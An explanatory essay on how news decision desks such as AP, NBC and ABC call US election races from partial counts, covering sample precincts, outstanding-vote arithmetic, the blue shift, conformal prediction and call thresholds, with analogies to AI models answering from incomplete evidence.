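# What News Decision Desks Can Teach AI Systems About Announcing Conclusions From Partial Evidence

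## What is a decision desk, and what does it have in common with an AI system?

A decision desk is the team in a news organisation that decides when to announce the winner of an election. This announcement, known as a call, comes before the official result. In the United States, desks make some calls the minute the polls close and others after days of counting. Calls have no legal force, but they are how most Americans learn who won.

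An AI assistant that answers a question from incomplete information does something similar, usually without a desk's explicit rules about how sure it must be. Race calling is worth studying for this reason and because its practitioners have had to account for their mistakes in public. After the networks wrongly called Florida in the 2000 presidential election, their executives explained to Congress in detail how their desks worked.

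### Why news organisations announce winners

The United States has no national body that collects and releases election results. *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* (Sweedler, 2025) explains that thousands of local offices run elections under standards that each state sets, and many states offer no up-to-date tally of their own. Official certification typically takes weeks.

The Associated Press (AP), a nonprofit news cooperative, has reported election results since 1848, when its editors reported that Zachary Taylor had won the presidency. It hires people to work with local election officials and send in vote totals by phone or electronically as soon as they are available. AP planned to deploy more than 4,000 of these workers for the 2026 midterms, according to *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (Singh, 2026). On a general election night,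 AP may update its count 21,000 times in an hour.

Counting and calling are separate jobs. The count is a running record of the ballots that officials have reported, and the call is an inference from that record and other evidence. Many outlets buy both. The Wall Street Journal and MS NOW took AP's calls in 2026, while Fox News and CBS News took AP's count and made their own calls. The New York Times follows AP in most contests and reviews the competitive ones independently.

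### Who sits on a desk, and what they receive

AP's team consists of political reporters and editors, data scientists, data analysts and public opinion researchers, nearly all of them full-time employees, according to the Associated Press' *How we declare winners*. The head of NBC's desk in 2020 was John Lapinski, a political science professor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Krueger profiled for the university's alumni magazine.

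The fullest description of how a desk is organized is an ABC News statement that U.S. Congress (2001) printed with its hearing on the Florida calls. An experienced election journalist ran the desk and oversaw four teams of two. Three teams divided the states between them, and the fourth followed selected House races. ABC could not project a race unless both members of the team agreed. Another pair watched the overall presidential contest and the fight for the Senate, and two more experts worked at the data supplier's headquarters. Decision Desk HQ, a commercial firm that counts votes and calls races for outlets such as NewsNation and The Hill, goes further and requires unanimity plus the signature of its head of data science. People make the decisions at all these desks, although they use a lot of statistical software.

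The evidence that reaches a decision desk changes as the night goes on. It starts with the exit poll, a survey of voters as they leave their polling places. Because so many Americans now vote early or by mail, pollsters combine those interviews with surveys of people who don't vote in person on election day. The 2026 version, run by the research firm SSRS, used mailed invitations, phone and text interviews and online panels as well as interviewers at selected precincts. It had about 79,500 respondents. Women favoured Democrats by 58 percent to 40, and men split evenly, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

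Those next-day tables can't be used to judge how accurate the poll was on election night, because researchers reweight the survey to match the actual result after officials count the votes, as Agiesta notes in *What to know about exit polls and how they've changed*.

Real votes start to replace survey answers after the polls close. Some of the first useful counts come from sample precincts, voting districts that analysts pick in advance because their early returns help estimate the statewide result. If a precinct that split evenly at the last election now goes 54 to 46 for the Republican, and others across the state have moved the same way, the desk has evidence that places yet to report may have shifted too. The media-watch group FAIR reports that 3,500 sample precincts were used nationwide in 2000, including 110 in Florida. County totals follow and gradually replace the sample.

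The desk also needs to track the outstanding vote, which is the estimated number of ballots cast but not yet counted. On the morning after the 2026 midterms, ABC's results page showed about 636,000 votes in Maine's Senate race, or 86 percent of the expected total, which leaves roughly 100,000 ballots outstanding. The leader was ahead by 49,000. Both the 86 percent and the 100,000 depend on an estimate of turnout, which desks revise as the night goes on.

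ABC's statement lists what its analysts weighed against all this. They compared the lead with the margin of error, and checked whether the various statistical models agreed and how far the exit poll had missed in precincts where they could compare it with real votes. They also considered the state's history of absentee voting and any warnings from the data supplier about collection problems. NBC Chicago's *How the NBC News Decision Desk Calls Races on Midterm Election Night* (2022) describes a similar order of evidence, in which exit polls settle only the uncompetitive races and most calls wait for precinct and county returns.

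### Projection and declaration

Desks disagree about what a call means. Most networks make projections, which are statistical forecasts of the winner. David Westin, then president of ABC News, told the U.S. Congress that a projection is "a statistical estimate which always has a margin of error in it". NBC News calls a candidate the "projected winner" when it forecasts that the candidate will win, and the "apparent winner" when the result is close enough that a recount or a check of the reported figures might matter.

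AP rejects this vocabulary, saying that it "does not make projections or name apparent or likely winners". It instead declares that a race is already decided, and it waits to do so until the trailing candidates have no path to victory.

In practice, declaring a winner is closer to projecting one than the words suggest. Sweedler says AP estimates the number of ballots still to come when officials give no exact figure, so "cannot catch up" is also a conclusion from incomplete data. Declarations have also been wrong. AP offers the 2000 election as an example of its caution because it never called the presidency for George W. Bush or Al Gore. But AP's president at the time, Louis Boccardi, told the U.S. Congress that it had called Florida for Gore early in the evening and withdrawn the call about two hours later. He referred to that call as a "projection". Other newsrooms still blur the terms.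 In November 2026, ABC News' live page carried a headline that described AP as "projecting" the Nevada governor's race.

Projections and declarations seem to differ in how strict they are. A projection openly carries a small chance of error, while a declaration is supposed to carry none, and AP doesn't put a number on whatever doubt remains.

### Where the data come from

Stationing people at thousands of county offices is expensive, and news organisations have shared the cost since 1964. That year AP, the wire service UPI and the three big networks set up the News Election Service to tabulate votes. The networks ran separate exit polls until about 1990, when they pooled those too. The two pools then merged into Voter News Service (VNS). Histories often date VNS from 1990, when joint exit polling began, but its director and AP both told the U.S. Congress that the merger happened in 1993,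 and ABC put it in 1994.

On election day in 2000, VNS had more than 40,000 people working and sent its owners vote counts, exit polls, statistical models and its own projections. The owners closed it in January 2003, after the Florida errors and a computer failure on election night in 2002.

They replaced it the same year with the National Election Pool, which hired Edison Research for its exit polls. As more people voted early or by mail, election-day interviews at polling places covered less of the electorate, and the members split over how to respond (Poynter, 2024). AP and Fox News left in 2017, and AP built a new survey, VoteCast, which relied heavily on people's own reports of whether they were voting. ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN stayed with Edison, which kept polling-place interviews as its main method and added others.

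The two camps reunited in October 2025. ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN agreed to use AP's vote count for the 2026 and 2028 elections (TheWrap, *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections*, 2025), and SSRS bought Edison. SSRS then combined the methods of the two rival surveys in a single survey, the Voter Poll (SSRS, 2025).

In November 2026 the desks at ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC all used the same vote count and the same voter survey, but differed in their models and judgement. Decision Desk HQ, the main alternative, gathers most of its votes from official election websites, partly with automated software, and sends reporters for the rest. When desks share a source, one mistake can reach all of them at once, and viewers may not realise it. *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* found that the networks in 2000 mostly failed to acknowledge their common supplier,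 which made identical calls look like independent confirmation.

Associated Press' *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026) announces a deal to supply OpenAI with AP's vote counts for national, state and big-city races through the 2028 general election, for use in ChatGPT and other OpenAI services. Someone who asks ChatGPT who won a race when two thirds of the ballots have been counted is asking it to do what a decision desk does, which is to judge the result from a partial count.

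### The same problem without the election

The general problem is that someone wants an answer before all the evidence has arrived. The order in which the evidence arrives is related to the answer, so the early pieces are not a fair sample of the whole. Whoever has to reply can state a conclusion, state it with a qualification, or wait.

The meaning of an early lead depends on the order in which a state counts its votes. Since 2020, Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to vote by mail. Sweedler points out that an early Republican lead will therefore probably shrink in a state that counts election-day votes first, but may be the first sign of a comfortable Republican win in a state that counts mail ballots first. Counting more votes of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, so an analyst has to know how the votes in hand came to be counted first.

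Suppose someone tells an AI assistant that they have a headache and a stiff neck, and asks what is wrong. A bad night's sleep could cause both, but so could meningitis, which is much rarer and more dangerous. The person hasn't mentioned facts that would help to tell the two apart, such as whether they have a fever or a rash. They reported only what they happened to notice and thought worth typing, so the two symptoms aren't a random sample of the facts about them. The assistant can answer that it is muscle strain, answer that strain is likely but that a fever would make meningitis more likely, or ask about a fever before answering.

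Decision desks routinely abstain, which means they decline to state a conclusion because the evidence does not yet support one. In 2000, ABC never projected a winner in Oregon's presidential race, which stayed open for several days until officials had counted the last absentee ballots. AP has two phrases for this. "Too early to call" generally means many votes are still to come, and "too close to call" means there is no clear winner even with nearly all the votes counted.

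How often a decision desk or an AI system should abstain depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant says it is 90 percent sure on a hundred occasions, and about ninety of those answers are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. NBC's desk requires at least 99.5 percent confidence before it projects a winner, but that threshold is meaningful only if the desk's confidence is calibrated.

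A decision desk's overall record can be weak evidence of how it will do in a close race, because many contests are easy. The director of VNS told the U.S. Congress that its methods had been right 99.8 percent of the time in nearly 900 contests since 1990. Easy calls raise that kind of average. In 2000, for example, ABC projected the presidential winner in 27 states and the District of Columbia as soon as the polls closed. An AI system's average accuracy can mislead in the same way if most of the questions people ask it are simple.

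The comparison has limits. An assistant can ask the person for the missing fact, while a desk can press officials for totals but can't make them count faster. However, the desk can eventually check every call against a certified result, whereas the person with the stiff neck may never come back to tell the assistant what caused it.

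## How does a desk work out the winner from part of the count?

A desk estimates the votes it hasn't seen from the votes and survey answers it has. *The Blue Shift in the 2020 Election*, a study by Curiel, Stewart and Williams from MIT's election data lab, describes desks as using surveys and voting history, models that predict the final margin, and arithmetic about the ballots still to come. Most desks mix these methods, relying most on surveys when the polls close and on arithmetic near the end of the count.

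### Calls with no votes counted

In 2020 AP called 26 states as soon as their polls closed. It based these calls on its VoteCast survey and data such as early-voting statistics, without using any returns.

This works in lopsided states because the evidence can be far off on the margin and still identify the winner. If a survey puts a candidate 25 points ahead in a state that the same party won by 22 points last time, only an extraordinary polling failure would make the call wrong. A 3-point lead in the same survey would be very weak evidence. Edison/Mitofsky (2005), the pollsters' own review of errors in the 2004 exit polls, found that the choice of polling places was not to blame. That leaves the interviews at those places, where one candidate's supporters may have been more willing to answer. Sending interviewers to more polling places would not fix that kind of error.

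Some desks wait a few minutes for the first returns, to check that they look as expected. Even so, a desk can call a race long before the count is finished. AP called California, Illinois, Maryland, Mississippi and New Jersey at poll closing, and a day later each still had enough uncounted ballots for the trailing candidate to win in theory.

### Scaling up from sample precincts

When the desk can't call a race from surveys, it uses real votes from its sample precincts. This approach is about as old as television coverage of elections. According to *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011), CBS used an early computer, the UNIVAC, and a model by the statistician Max Woodbury to predict the 1952 presidential result from early returns.

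The raw percentages in a sample can mislead, because the precincts may lean toward one party. The ratio estimator deals with this by measuring change. It compares each party's vote in the sample with its vote in the same precincts at an earlier election, and scales the earlier statewide result by the same proportion:

estimated statewide vote = past statewide vote × (sample vote now ÷ sample vote then)

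The idea is much older than election forecasting. Laplace used it to estimate the population of France from the number of births, as Auerbach (2021), in *Ratio estimation*, explains. In an invented state that split evenly last time, it might work like this:

| | Sample, last time | Sample, now | Ratio | State, last time | State, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 24,000 | 22,800 | 0.95 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
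| Republican | 16,000 | 17,600 | 1.10 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

The Democrat has 56 percent of the votes in the sample, but the estimated statewide result is a Republican win by 150,000 votes. This is because the sampled precincts are Democratic, and the Democrat is doing worse in them than a candidate who tied statewide.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the state has changed in the same proportion as the sample, and it depends on which past election the desk uses for comparison. Suppose the desk instead uses the last governor's race. In that race, the Democrat received 21,000 votes in these precincts and 900,000 statewide, and the Republican received 17,000 and 1,050,000. The same returns would now project a Republican lead of about 110,000. In the early decades, analysts used the past election that political scientists thought most similar to the current one. A poor choice of past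 race contributed to the errors in Florida in 2000.

The polling blog Mystery Pollster (2004) described how the networks' pool combined vote counts from sample precincts with the exit polls during election night, and added that the pool had disclosed very little about its models.

### Comparing counties with their own past

As county totals come in, the desk can compare each county's results with its own voting record. *How the Decision Desk Works* (Trussler, 2023), a teaching text written for the NBC desk, shows why this helps, using an invented state of 15 counties that the Democrat wins with 58.2 percent. In the first of 18 updates, only five counties have reported any votes, and the Democrat has 27.8 percent of the vote so far. An analyst who relied on that percentage would pick the wrong winner, and the raw figure doesn't come close to the final result until the 12th or 13th update.

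A better method is to measure how much each reporting county's vote has shifted since the last election, average those shifts, and apply the average to the counties that haven't reported any votes. Counties often shift by similar amounts. In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro's share in the 2022 governor's race was about 7 points higher than Joe Biden's in 2020, and the gain was fairly even across the state.

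In the invented state, this method gives roughly the right answer from the first update, although the evidence behind it is thin. The five counties have moved 2.4 points toward the Democrat on average, but nearly all of that comes from one county that moved by almost 12. (Trussler's code also subtracts this shift where it should add it, which helps to explain why the first estimates come out a little low.)

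The desk also has to predict how many people voted in each county. Trussler's model starts with an estimate of 95 percent of the previous turnout. By the 12th update, four counties have finished counting, with turnout between 68 and 91 percent of the previous level, so the model lowers its estimate for the other counties to 79 percent. Errors in this estimate matter most when they differ between counties. If turnout falls equally everywhere, the statewide percentages barely change, but if it falls mainly in Democratic cities, the Democrat's share of the state vote falls too.

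Counties don't always shift by the same amount. Suburbs shifted a lot in 2020 and rural counties did not. NBC therefore divides a state into groups of similar counties and estimates a separate shift and turnout for each group. Votes from part of a county can also mislead, so in its model for primaries, Decision Desk HQ concentrates on counties and townships that have finished or nearly finished counting.

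The usual margin-of-error formulas assume a random sample, which early returns are not. NBC instead reruns its model on past elections and records how wrong it was at each stage of the night. Trussler demonstrates the idea with 500 simulated counts. The standard deviation of the error, a measure of its typical size, falls from 1.6 percentage points at the first update to 0.3 at the second-to-last. A desk that uses this method assumes that tonight's errors will resemble those of past elections.

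### Can the trailing candidate catch up?

Late in the night, the desk asks whether enough votes remain to change the result. Suppose the leader is ahead by *M* votes, and *U* votes for the two leading candidates are still outstanding. If the trailing candidate wins a share *s* of them, the leader gets the rest, and the gap closes by *sU* − (1 − *s*)*U*, which equals (2*s* − 1)*U*. The trailing candidate wins only if this is more than *M*:

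(2*s* − 1)*U* > *M*, so *s* > (1 + *M*/*U*)/2

The right-hand side is the required share. In the Maine Senate race described earlier, the lead was 49,000 votes and roughly 100,000 ballots were outstanding, so the required share was about 74 percent. If the lead is larger than the outstanding vote, the required share is over 100 percent and the trailing candidate cannot win.

The answer is very sensitive to *U*. Imagine that officials have counted 1.9 million votes and the leader is ahead by 30,000. The desk thinks 100,000 votes are outstanding, which makes the required share 65 percent. Most of the remaining ballots came by mail, and the trailing candidate has been winning 62 percent of the mail vote. The leader looks safe, as long as the desk is right about the 100,000:

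| Outstanding votes | Portion counted | Required share | Result if the trailing candidate wins 62 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 96.9% | 75% | Leader wins by 15,600 |
| 100,000 | 95.0% | 65% | Leader wins by 6,000 |
| 125,000 | 93.8% | 62% | Tie |
| 150,000 | 92.7% | 60% | Trailing candidate wins by 6,000 |
| 200,000 | 90.5% | 57.5% | Trailing candidate wins by 18,000 |

A desk that believed officials had counted 95 percent of the vote, when they had counted just under 93 percent, would call this race for the wrong candidate.

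As in Maine, *U* is often only an estimate. The percentage of precincts reporting is a worse guide to what is left, because precincts differ in size. A count can look nearly finished when many small precincts have reported and a few large ones have not (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020, *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post*). According to OpenNews, Ken Cuccinelli seemed to have a solid lead in Virginia's 2013 governor's race with 10 percent of precincts reporting, and some readers were surprised when he lost.

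After the 2020 election, Curiel and colleagues used the final number of votes to calculate how the required share changed during Michigan's count. At midnight, with half the ballots counted, Biden had 44.7 percent and needed 55.1 percent of the rest. By 6 a.m. his share had risen to 47.7 percent, but he needed 59.3 percent of the remaining ballots because he was catching up too slowly for the number left. He did much better in the later ballots and took the lead by about 9 a.m. By 7 p.m. he was ahead by 103,755 votes with 93,910 left to count, so Donald Trump could no longer win.

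AP called Michigan for Biden at 5:56 p.m., when most of the remaining votes were in Detroit, Flint and Kalamazoo, all Democratic cities. Rosin of Edison Research told 9News that if a Democrat is ahead and the outstanding votes are mostly in Democratic areas, the lead will only grow. A desk therefore has to compare the share of the remaining votes that the trailing candidate needs with the share that candidate is likely to get.

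AP usually called states before the trailing candidate was mathematically eliminated. It called Pennsylvania 87 hours after the polls closed, but Trump could in theory have won until hour 287. When AP and the networks declared Biden president-elect on November 7, ten states still had enough uncounted ballots to change their result. AP's declarations therefore rest partly on a judgement about how the remaining ballots will split.

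AP waited nine days to call North Carolina for Trump, although in hindsight his lead was unbeatable within four hours. The state accepted mail ballots until November 12 if voters had posted them by election day, and nobody knew how many would arrive.

### Why early votes mislead

The ballots already counted are often a poor guide to how the outstanding ones will split, because the order of counting is related to party. Some states let officials process mail ballots, which now lean Democratic, before election day, while others make them wait. Large cities also tend to report more slowly than small counties. Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist who later joined the CBS team, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that in 2000 the media had not understood how election administration was changing.

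In Georgia in 2020, Biden had 47.1 percent of the two-party vote after the first hour of reporting and 45.0 percent by 11 p.m. He won 57 percent of the 1.4 million votes reported over the next four hours and finished with a bare majority. Anyone extrapolating from the 3.3 million votes counted by 11 p.m. would have projected a comfortable Trump win.

Election scholars call the tendency of late-counted votes to favour Democrats the "blue shift". Curiel and colleagues measured it in 2020 by comparing the count on the Thursday morning after the election with the final result. Nationally, the votes counted after that morning raised Biden's share by one point, almost exactly the same shift as Hillary Clinton's in 2016. But the shift varied much more between states than it had in 2016. Alaska moved 10.3 points toward Biden, and New Jersey moved 3.3 points toward Trump.

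The shifts on election night were larger but mostly short-lived. Four hours after polls closed, the count in 28 states was within two points of the final two-party share. That rose to 39 states after eight hours, and to all but five after 48 hours. A two-point difference can change who is ahead in a close state like Georgia, but not in a lopsided one like Wyoming.

It was also hard to find a rule for which candidate the early counts would favor. After four hours, they tended to overstate Trump's support in eastern states and Biden's in western ones. In Nevada, Biden had 52.4 percent after four hours, 50.3 percent after eight, and 51.2 percent in the end. Counties with a lot of mail ballots, which many people had expected to report late, did so in only about half the states.

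One remedy is to treat a county's mail ballots and election-day ballots as if they came from two separate counties, each with its own past results. Trussler, who describes this approach, says that the data on ballot types are full of errors and that NBC's models for them worked in "maybe 3 states". The method also assumes that the mail ballots counted so far resemble those still to come. Trussler blames that assumption for Fox News calling Arizona too early in 2020, although Biden did win the state.

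### A model for votes that arrive in rounds

Desks publish little about their models, so outsiders learn more from academic models. *Forecasting Elections from Partial Information Using a Bayesian Model* (Deb, Roy and Das, 2024) tests one on the 2020 state election in Bihar, India, where officials counted the votes for each of the 243 seats in 25 to 51 rounds.

The model treats each candidate's share in a round as a fixed level of support plus random variation for that round. It first estimates support from the previous election's vote shares, then updates the estimate as each round arrives. It then simulates the remaining rounds many times and records how often each candidate wins. The researchers let it call a seat once officials had counted half the votes, if one candidate had at least a 99.5 percent chance of winning and a predicted margin of at least 5 percent of the remaining votes.

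The model called 227 of the 243 seats correctly (93 percent) and 14 wrongly, and never called the other two. If its probabilities had been accurate, the 99.5 percent rule would have produced about one wrong call among its 241 calls instead of 14. When the researchers required 90 percent of the votes to be counted before a call, the model made one mistake and left seven seats uncalled.

Most of the mistakes were in close seats, but one was in Baisi, where the winner finished 16,312 votes ahead. The model called Baisi for the wrong candidate with nearly 55 percent of the votes counted. When Deb and colleagues shuffled the order of Baisi's rounds many times and reran the model, it called the seat correctly 99.97 percent of the time. The votes were the same, so the order in which officials had counted them must have caused the error.

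They also tried the model on 11 American swing states. They didn't have the real order in which counties reported, so they fed it whole counties in 100 random orders. It did well in Florida and New Hampshire but called Georgia wrongly in 40 of the 100 trials, Pennsylvania in 42 and Wisconsin in 45. Random ordering didn't help here because the counties differed too much. A few large ones decided each state, and the model treated them as variations on a common level of support. A model like NBC's, which compares each county with its own past results, would at least predict a Democratic lead in Milwaukee before any votes arrived from there.

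### Conformal prediction and the Washington Post model

The Washington Post has published more about its live model than most newsrooms. The Post built the model to show readers where the vote might end up, and its director of engineering said in Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) that the tool was "not designed to call races". But like a decision desk, the model has to estimate the vote in uncounted places and how wrong that estimate could be.

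The first version predicted only turnout, in Virginia's 2019 legislative elections. Its ranges were meant to contain the true figure 95 percent of the time. With three quarters of precincts reporting, they did so 86 percent of the time for the House of Delegates and 81 percent for the state Senate. Bronner and colleagues suspected that the order of reporting was partly responsible, since rural precincts reported first and turnout was probably high in the cities that followed.

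For 2020 the Post adopted conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of a range from the errors a model has actually made. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts, say, how much the Democratic vote in a county has changed since the last election.
2. Apply it to finished counties that played no part in fitting it, and record the size of each error.
3. Put the errors in order and find the size that covers the chosen share of them. For 90 percent coverage with 99 counties, this is the 90th smallest.
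4. Add that amount to the prediction for an uncounted county, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

If the 90th smallest error is 4 percentage points and the model predicts a 10 percent rise, the range runs from 6 to 14 percent. If the new county is no different in kind from the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so there is a 90 percent chance that it is among the 90 smallest and the range contains the county's actual result. This is true even when the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide. Because the argument doesn't depend on how the model works, researchers also use the method with language models.

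The condition that the new county is no different in kind from those already counted is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the counties was equally likely, so the missing county could just as easily have been among those already counted. The condition fails on election night because small places and places in eastern time zones report first.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues measured the problem using 2020 election results. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to build 90 percent ranges for 1,957 counties elsewhere. The ranges contained the true figure only 74 or 78 percent of the time, depending on the underlying model. When the researchers gave more weight to eastern counties whose populations resembled the county they were predicting, coverage rose to between 82 and 84 percent. They also proved a limit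 on the shortfall. That limit is small when the heavily weighted counties are similar to the new one, but a desk can't be sure on election night which counties those are.

The Post's 2020 model combined conformal prediction with quantile regression, which fits a low estimate and a high estimate instead of a single best guess. The range can therefore be lopsided. On election night, Biden's range extended much further up than down because results from suburbs that had finished counting suggested that he might do far better than Clinton had and was unlikely to do worse.

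Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) explains that the model's developers knew early counts were unrepresentative. They assumed that the change in a finished county's vote since 2016 would also appear in similar counties. When they tested the model on presidential elections back to 1992, its predictions closely matched the results. In 2020 it pointed to Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania for days before the counts were complete, and he won all three.

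Gibbs and Candès got less reassuring results in a later test, described in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). They rebuilt the core of the Post's method and fed it counties from east to west. Coverage fell well below 90 percent each time the count crossed into a new time zone. The order was artificial, so this stress test doesn't measure how the Post's model performed on election night.

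Gibbs and Candès also tried a correction that widens the ranges slightly after each miss and narrows them after each success. It kept coverage near 90 percent throughout. But it needs each county's result before predicting the next, and it guarantees coverage only on average over a long run of predictions. A desk calls one state at a particular moment, and could be badly wrong about it even while the average stays on target.

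A desk can't work out a range for the state from the county ranges alone, because the state range also depends on how the errors in different counties are related. Unrelated errors partly cancel when the desk adds up the counties, but errors in the same direction accumulate. *Election modeling in 2024*, by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, calls the Post's earlier model unstable and describes a replacement that estimates the statewide margin directly.

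The new model makes two predictions for a county that is partly counted. One uses patterns from finished counties to predict the result from the county's past vote, racial composition and education levels. The other starts from the county's current count and corrects it for the way late votes usually shift in that state. The model averages the two, giving more weight to whichever has been more accurate. It then simulates the night many times, with errors drawn from a conformal model, and uses the spread of the simulated results to set a 90 percent range for the state. This method still assumes that the remaining errors in different counties are independent. If late mail ballots differed from the model's predictions in the same direction across a state, the range would be too narrow.

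## How sure must a desk be before it calls a race?

A model can supply the probability that the leader will win, but people have to set the call threshold, the minimum probability at which they will announce a winner. NBC and ABC News both use 99.5 percent. Rick Klein, ABC's political director, described it as "the mathematical certainty that's the standard they use" in WABC's *How ABC News makes its Election Day projections* (2020). The threshold is slightly short of certainty, since a desk that made 200 calls at exactly that level should expect to get one wrong.

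Other desks have been vaguer. Ballotpedia's *How do major media outlets declare winners?* (2022) collects statements from the 2020 campaign, and those from CNN, CBS and Fox News give no numerical threshold. CNN's Washington bureau chief said only that the team needs enough votes to be confident, and the head of Fox's desk said the timing depends on the margin.

NBC also has a statistical standard for describing a race as "too close to call". The desk must be confident that the final margin will be under 5 points (NBC News, 2020). Until then the race is "too early to call", even if one candidate seems well ahead.

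### No calls before the polls close

NBC, ABC and AP all wait for the last scheduled poll closing in a state. Florida and Texas each cover two time zones and start releasing votes after the earlier closing. AP studies those votes but makes no call until the later closing, as WBUR's *How the AP is able to declare winners in states where polls just closed* (2024) explains.

The rule against calling a race before polls close has little to do with accuracy. Trump beat Biden by 44 points in Wyoming in 2020, and a week before the election a desk could have been more than 99.5 percent sure he would win the state. But even a correct call can do harm if it comes while people are still voting, because it might persuade some of them to stay home.

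AP also wants evidence from the election itself, even when history makes the outcome highly probable. Its VoteCast survey doesn't cover the District of Columbia, so AP makes no calls there when the polls close, even though Democrats always win the District by huge margins. Where AP does have a survey, it holds off if the results depart from the state's usual voting pattern.

### AP's limits for close races

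AP calls a race when the trailing candidates can no longer win. David Scott, who oversees AP's elections work, said it aims to be right every time, not "almost all of the time" (Meir, 2024, *How does AP call races?*). In the most important and closely contested races, every member of the decision team has to agree.

AP also sets some numerical limits. It may decline to call a race if the top two candidates are within 0.5 percentage points of each other, and on election night it may hold back in a state legislative race if the margin is under 2 points or 100 votes (AP, 2024). The 2020 version of the rules, in The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Associated Press determines election results* (2020), also had a 1,000-vote limit for US House races.

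Recounts are one reason for these limits. In Kentucky's 2019 governor's race, Andy Beshear finished election night 5,150 votes ahead, a margin of less than 0.4 percentage points. AP didn't call the race. It explained that it avoided calling races that could go to a recount because it didn't want to take sides in a disputed election.

AP has since relaxed this policy and now calls such a race if the lead is too large for a recount to overturn. The evidence supports the change. AP's researchers found at least 31 statewide recounts between 2000 and 2020, three of which changed the winner, according to The Times of Israel's *Why the AP hasn't called Georgia's close race* (2020). The original leads in those three races were 137, 215 and 261 votes. Beshear's lead was about 20 times the largest of these. AP called Wisconsin for Biden in 2020 despite the prospect of a recount, when he led by more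 than 20,000 votes but less than one point. The recount, in the state's two most populous counties, added 87 votes to his lead.

A limit on the margin gives much less protection against uncounted ballots. In 2018, AP and the networks called California's 21st congressional district for the Republican, David Valadao. His early lead was about 4,400 votes, more than four times the limit that AP published two years later. But thousands of ballots were uncounted, and late ballots in California have tended to favour Democrats. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that AP and the networks retracted the call on November 26, when the Democrat, TJ Cox, moved ahead by 436 votes. A recount would probably not have threatened a lead of 4,400, but the desk needed the required share to know whether the remaining ballots could.

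### Is AP's "certainty" a different standard?

AP usually declares a winner while the trailing candidate could still catch up in theory, so its certainty depends partly on judging how unlikely that is, even if nobody writes down a number.

AP's record is also consistent with a very high threshold, though AP has occasionally been certain and wrong. It puts its accuracy in recent general elections above 99.9 percent. In the 2024 primaries, it made two wrong calls in more than 2,500 contested races, both for seats in state legislatures.

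AP differs from the networks in the evidence it accepts. It says a party has won the House of Representatives only after declaring 218 individual winners from that party, even if a national model would have shown a near-certain majority hours earlier.

AP's question may also help race callers notice problems that a model leaves out. According to Action News Jax's *It's election season again. This is why and how AP calls races*, which carries AP's own account, AP tries to find out whether there is "any circumstance" in which the trailing candidate could catch up. One such circumstance is a mistake in the official figures, which AP says has historically been the main cause of its wrong calls.

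A probability from a model may not include that risk. Suppose a model gives the leader a 99.9 percent chance, assuming that the reported totals are correct. If there is a 1 percent chance that they contain an error large enough to make the race a coin toss, the leader's real chance is

0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.994

The desk's confidence is now below a 99.5 percent threshold, although the probability from its model is well above it. The threshold should apply to what statisticians call total error, which covers all the ways an estimate can be wrong, including sampling chance, bad data and wrong assumptions.

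AP's standard is therefore best understood as a very high probability combined with strict rules about evidence. Its weakness is that it sets no acceptable error rate. A desk with a 99.5 percent threshold can check whether it has made more mistakes than the threshold allows, but a desk that promises 100 percent can't use its standard to tell bad luck from a bad method, because even one mistake is too many.

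### What a threshold implies about costs

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong call is compared with how good a correct one is. Let a correct early call be worth *B*, let a wrong one cost *L*, and let silence be worth nothing. If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, the average value of calling the race is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Calling is better than silence when this is above zero, which happens when

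*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*)

Each threshold therefore implies a ratio between the two:

| Call threshold | Cost of a wrong call, as a multiple of the benefit of a correct one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.5% | 199 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A desk that calls a race once it is 99.5 percent sure is acting as if a wrong call were 199 times as bad as a correct one is good (99.5 divided by 0.5). Some schemes for grading AI systems' answers use the same formula.

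A ratio of 199 seems plausible because the benefit of an early call is small. The public will learn the winner anyway, so *B* is only the value of knowing sooner. A wrong call can mislead millions of people and make them less willing to believe the next one. Singh cites an October 2026 poll in which only 32 percent of Americans had high confidence in news organisations to report election results accurately.

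Under the formula, the threshold can vary by race. A wrong call for president does far more damage than a wrong call for a state legislative seat, but the public also gains more from an early answer. The threshold should be higher for the presidency only if the damage grows faster than the benefit. It probably does, since a wrong presidential call can lead a candidate to concede or encourage supporters to reject the final result.

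The number of calls matters too. If a desk made 218 calls, each with exactly a 99.5 percent chance of being right, and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all 218 were right would be 0.995 to the power of 218, or about one in three. Real desks do much better because most of their calls are far safer than the threshold requires.

### The value of waiting

The formula compares calling a race now with never calling it. A desk can also wait and call the race later, which raises the threshold for calling it now.

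Suppose that in an hour the desk will know the winner for certain, and that the delay reduces the value of the call by *d*. If the desk waits, it gets *B* − *d* whoever wins. Calling now is better only if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *B* − *d*

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *d*/(*B* + *L*)

If a wrong call is 199 times as bad as a correct one is good, and an hour's delay removes a tenth of the benefit, the threshold rises from 99.5 to 99.95 percent. If the delay would remove the whole benefit, *d* equals *B* and the threshold is 99.5 percent again, because the earlier formula assumes that waiting is worthless.

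An hour of counting rarely settles a race completely. With less informative data, the threshold for calling it falls between the two figures, and if no useful data is coming, the desk gains nothing by waiting.

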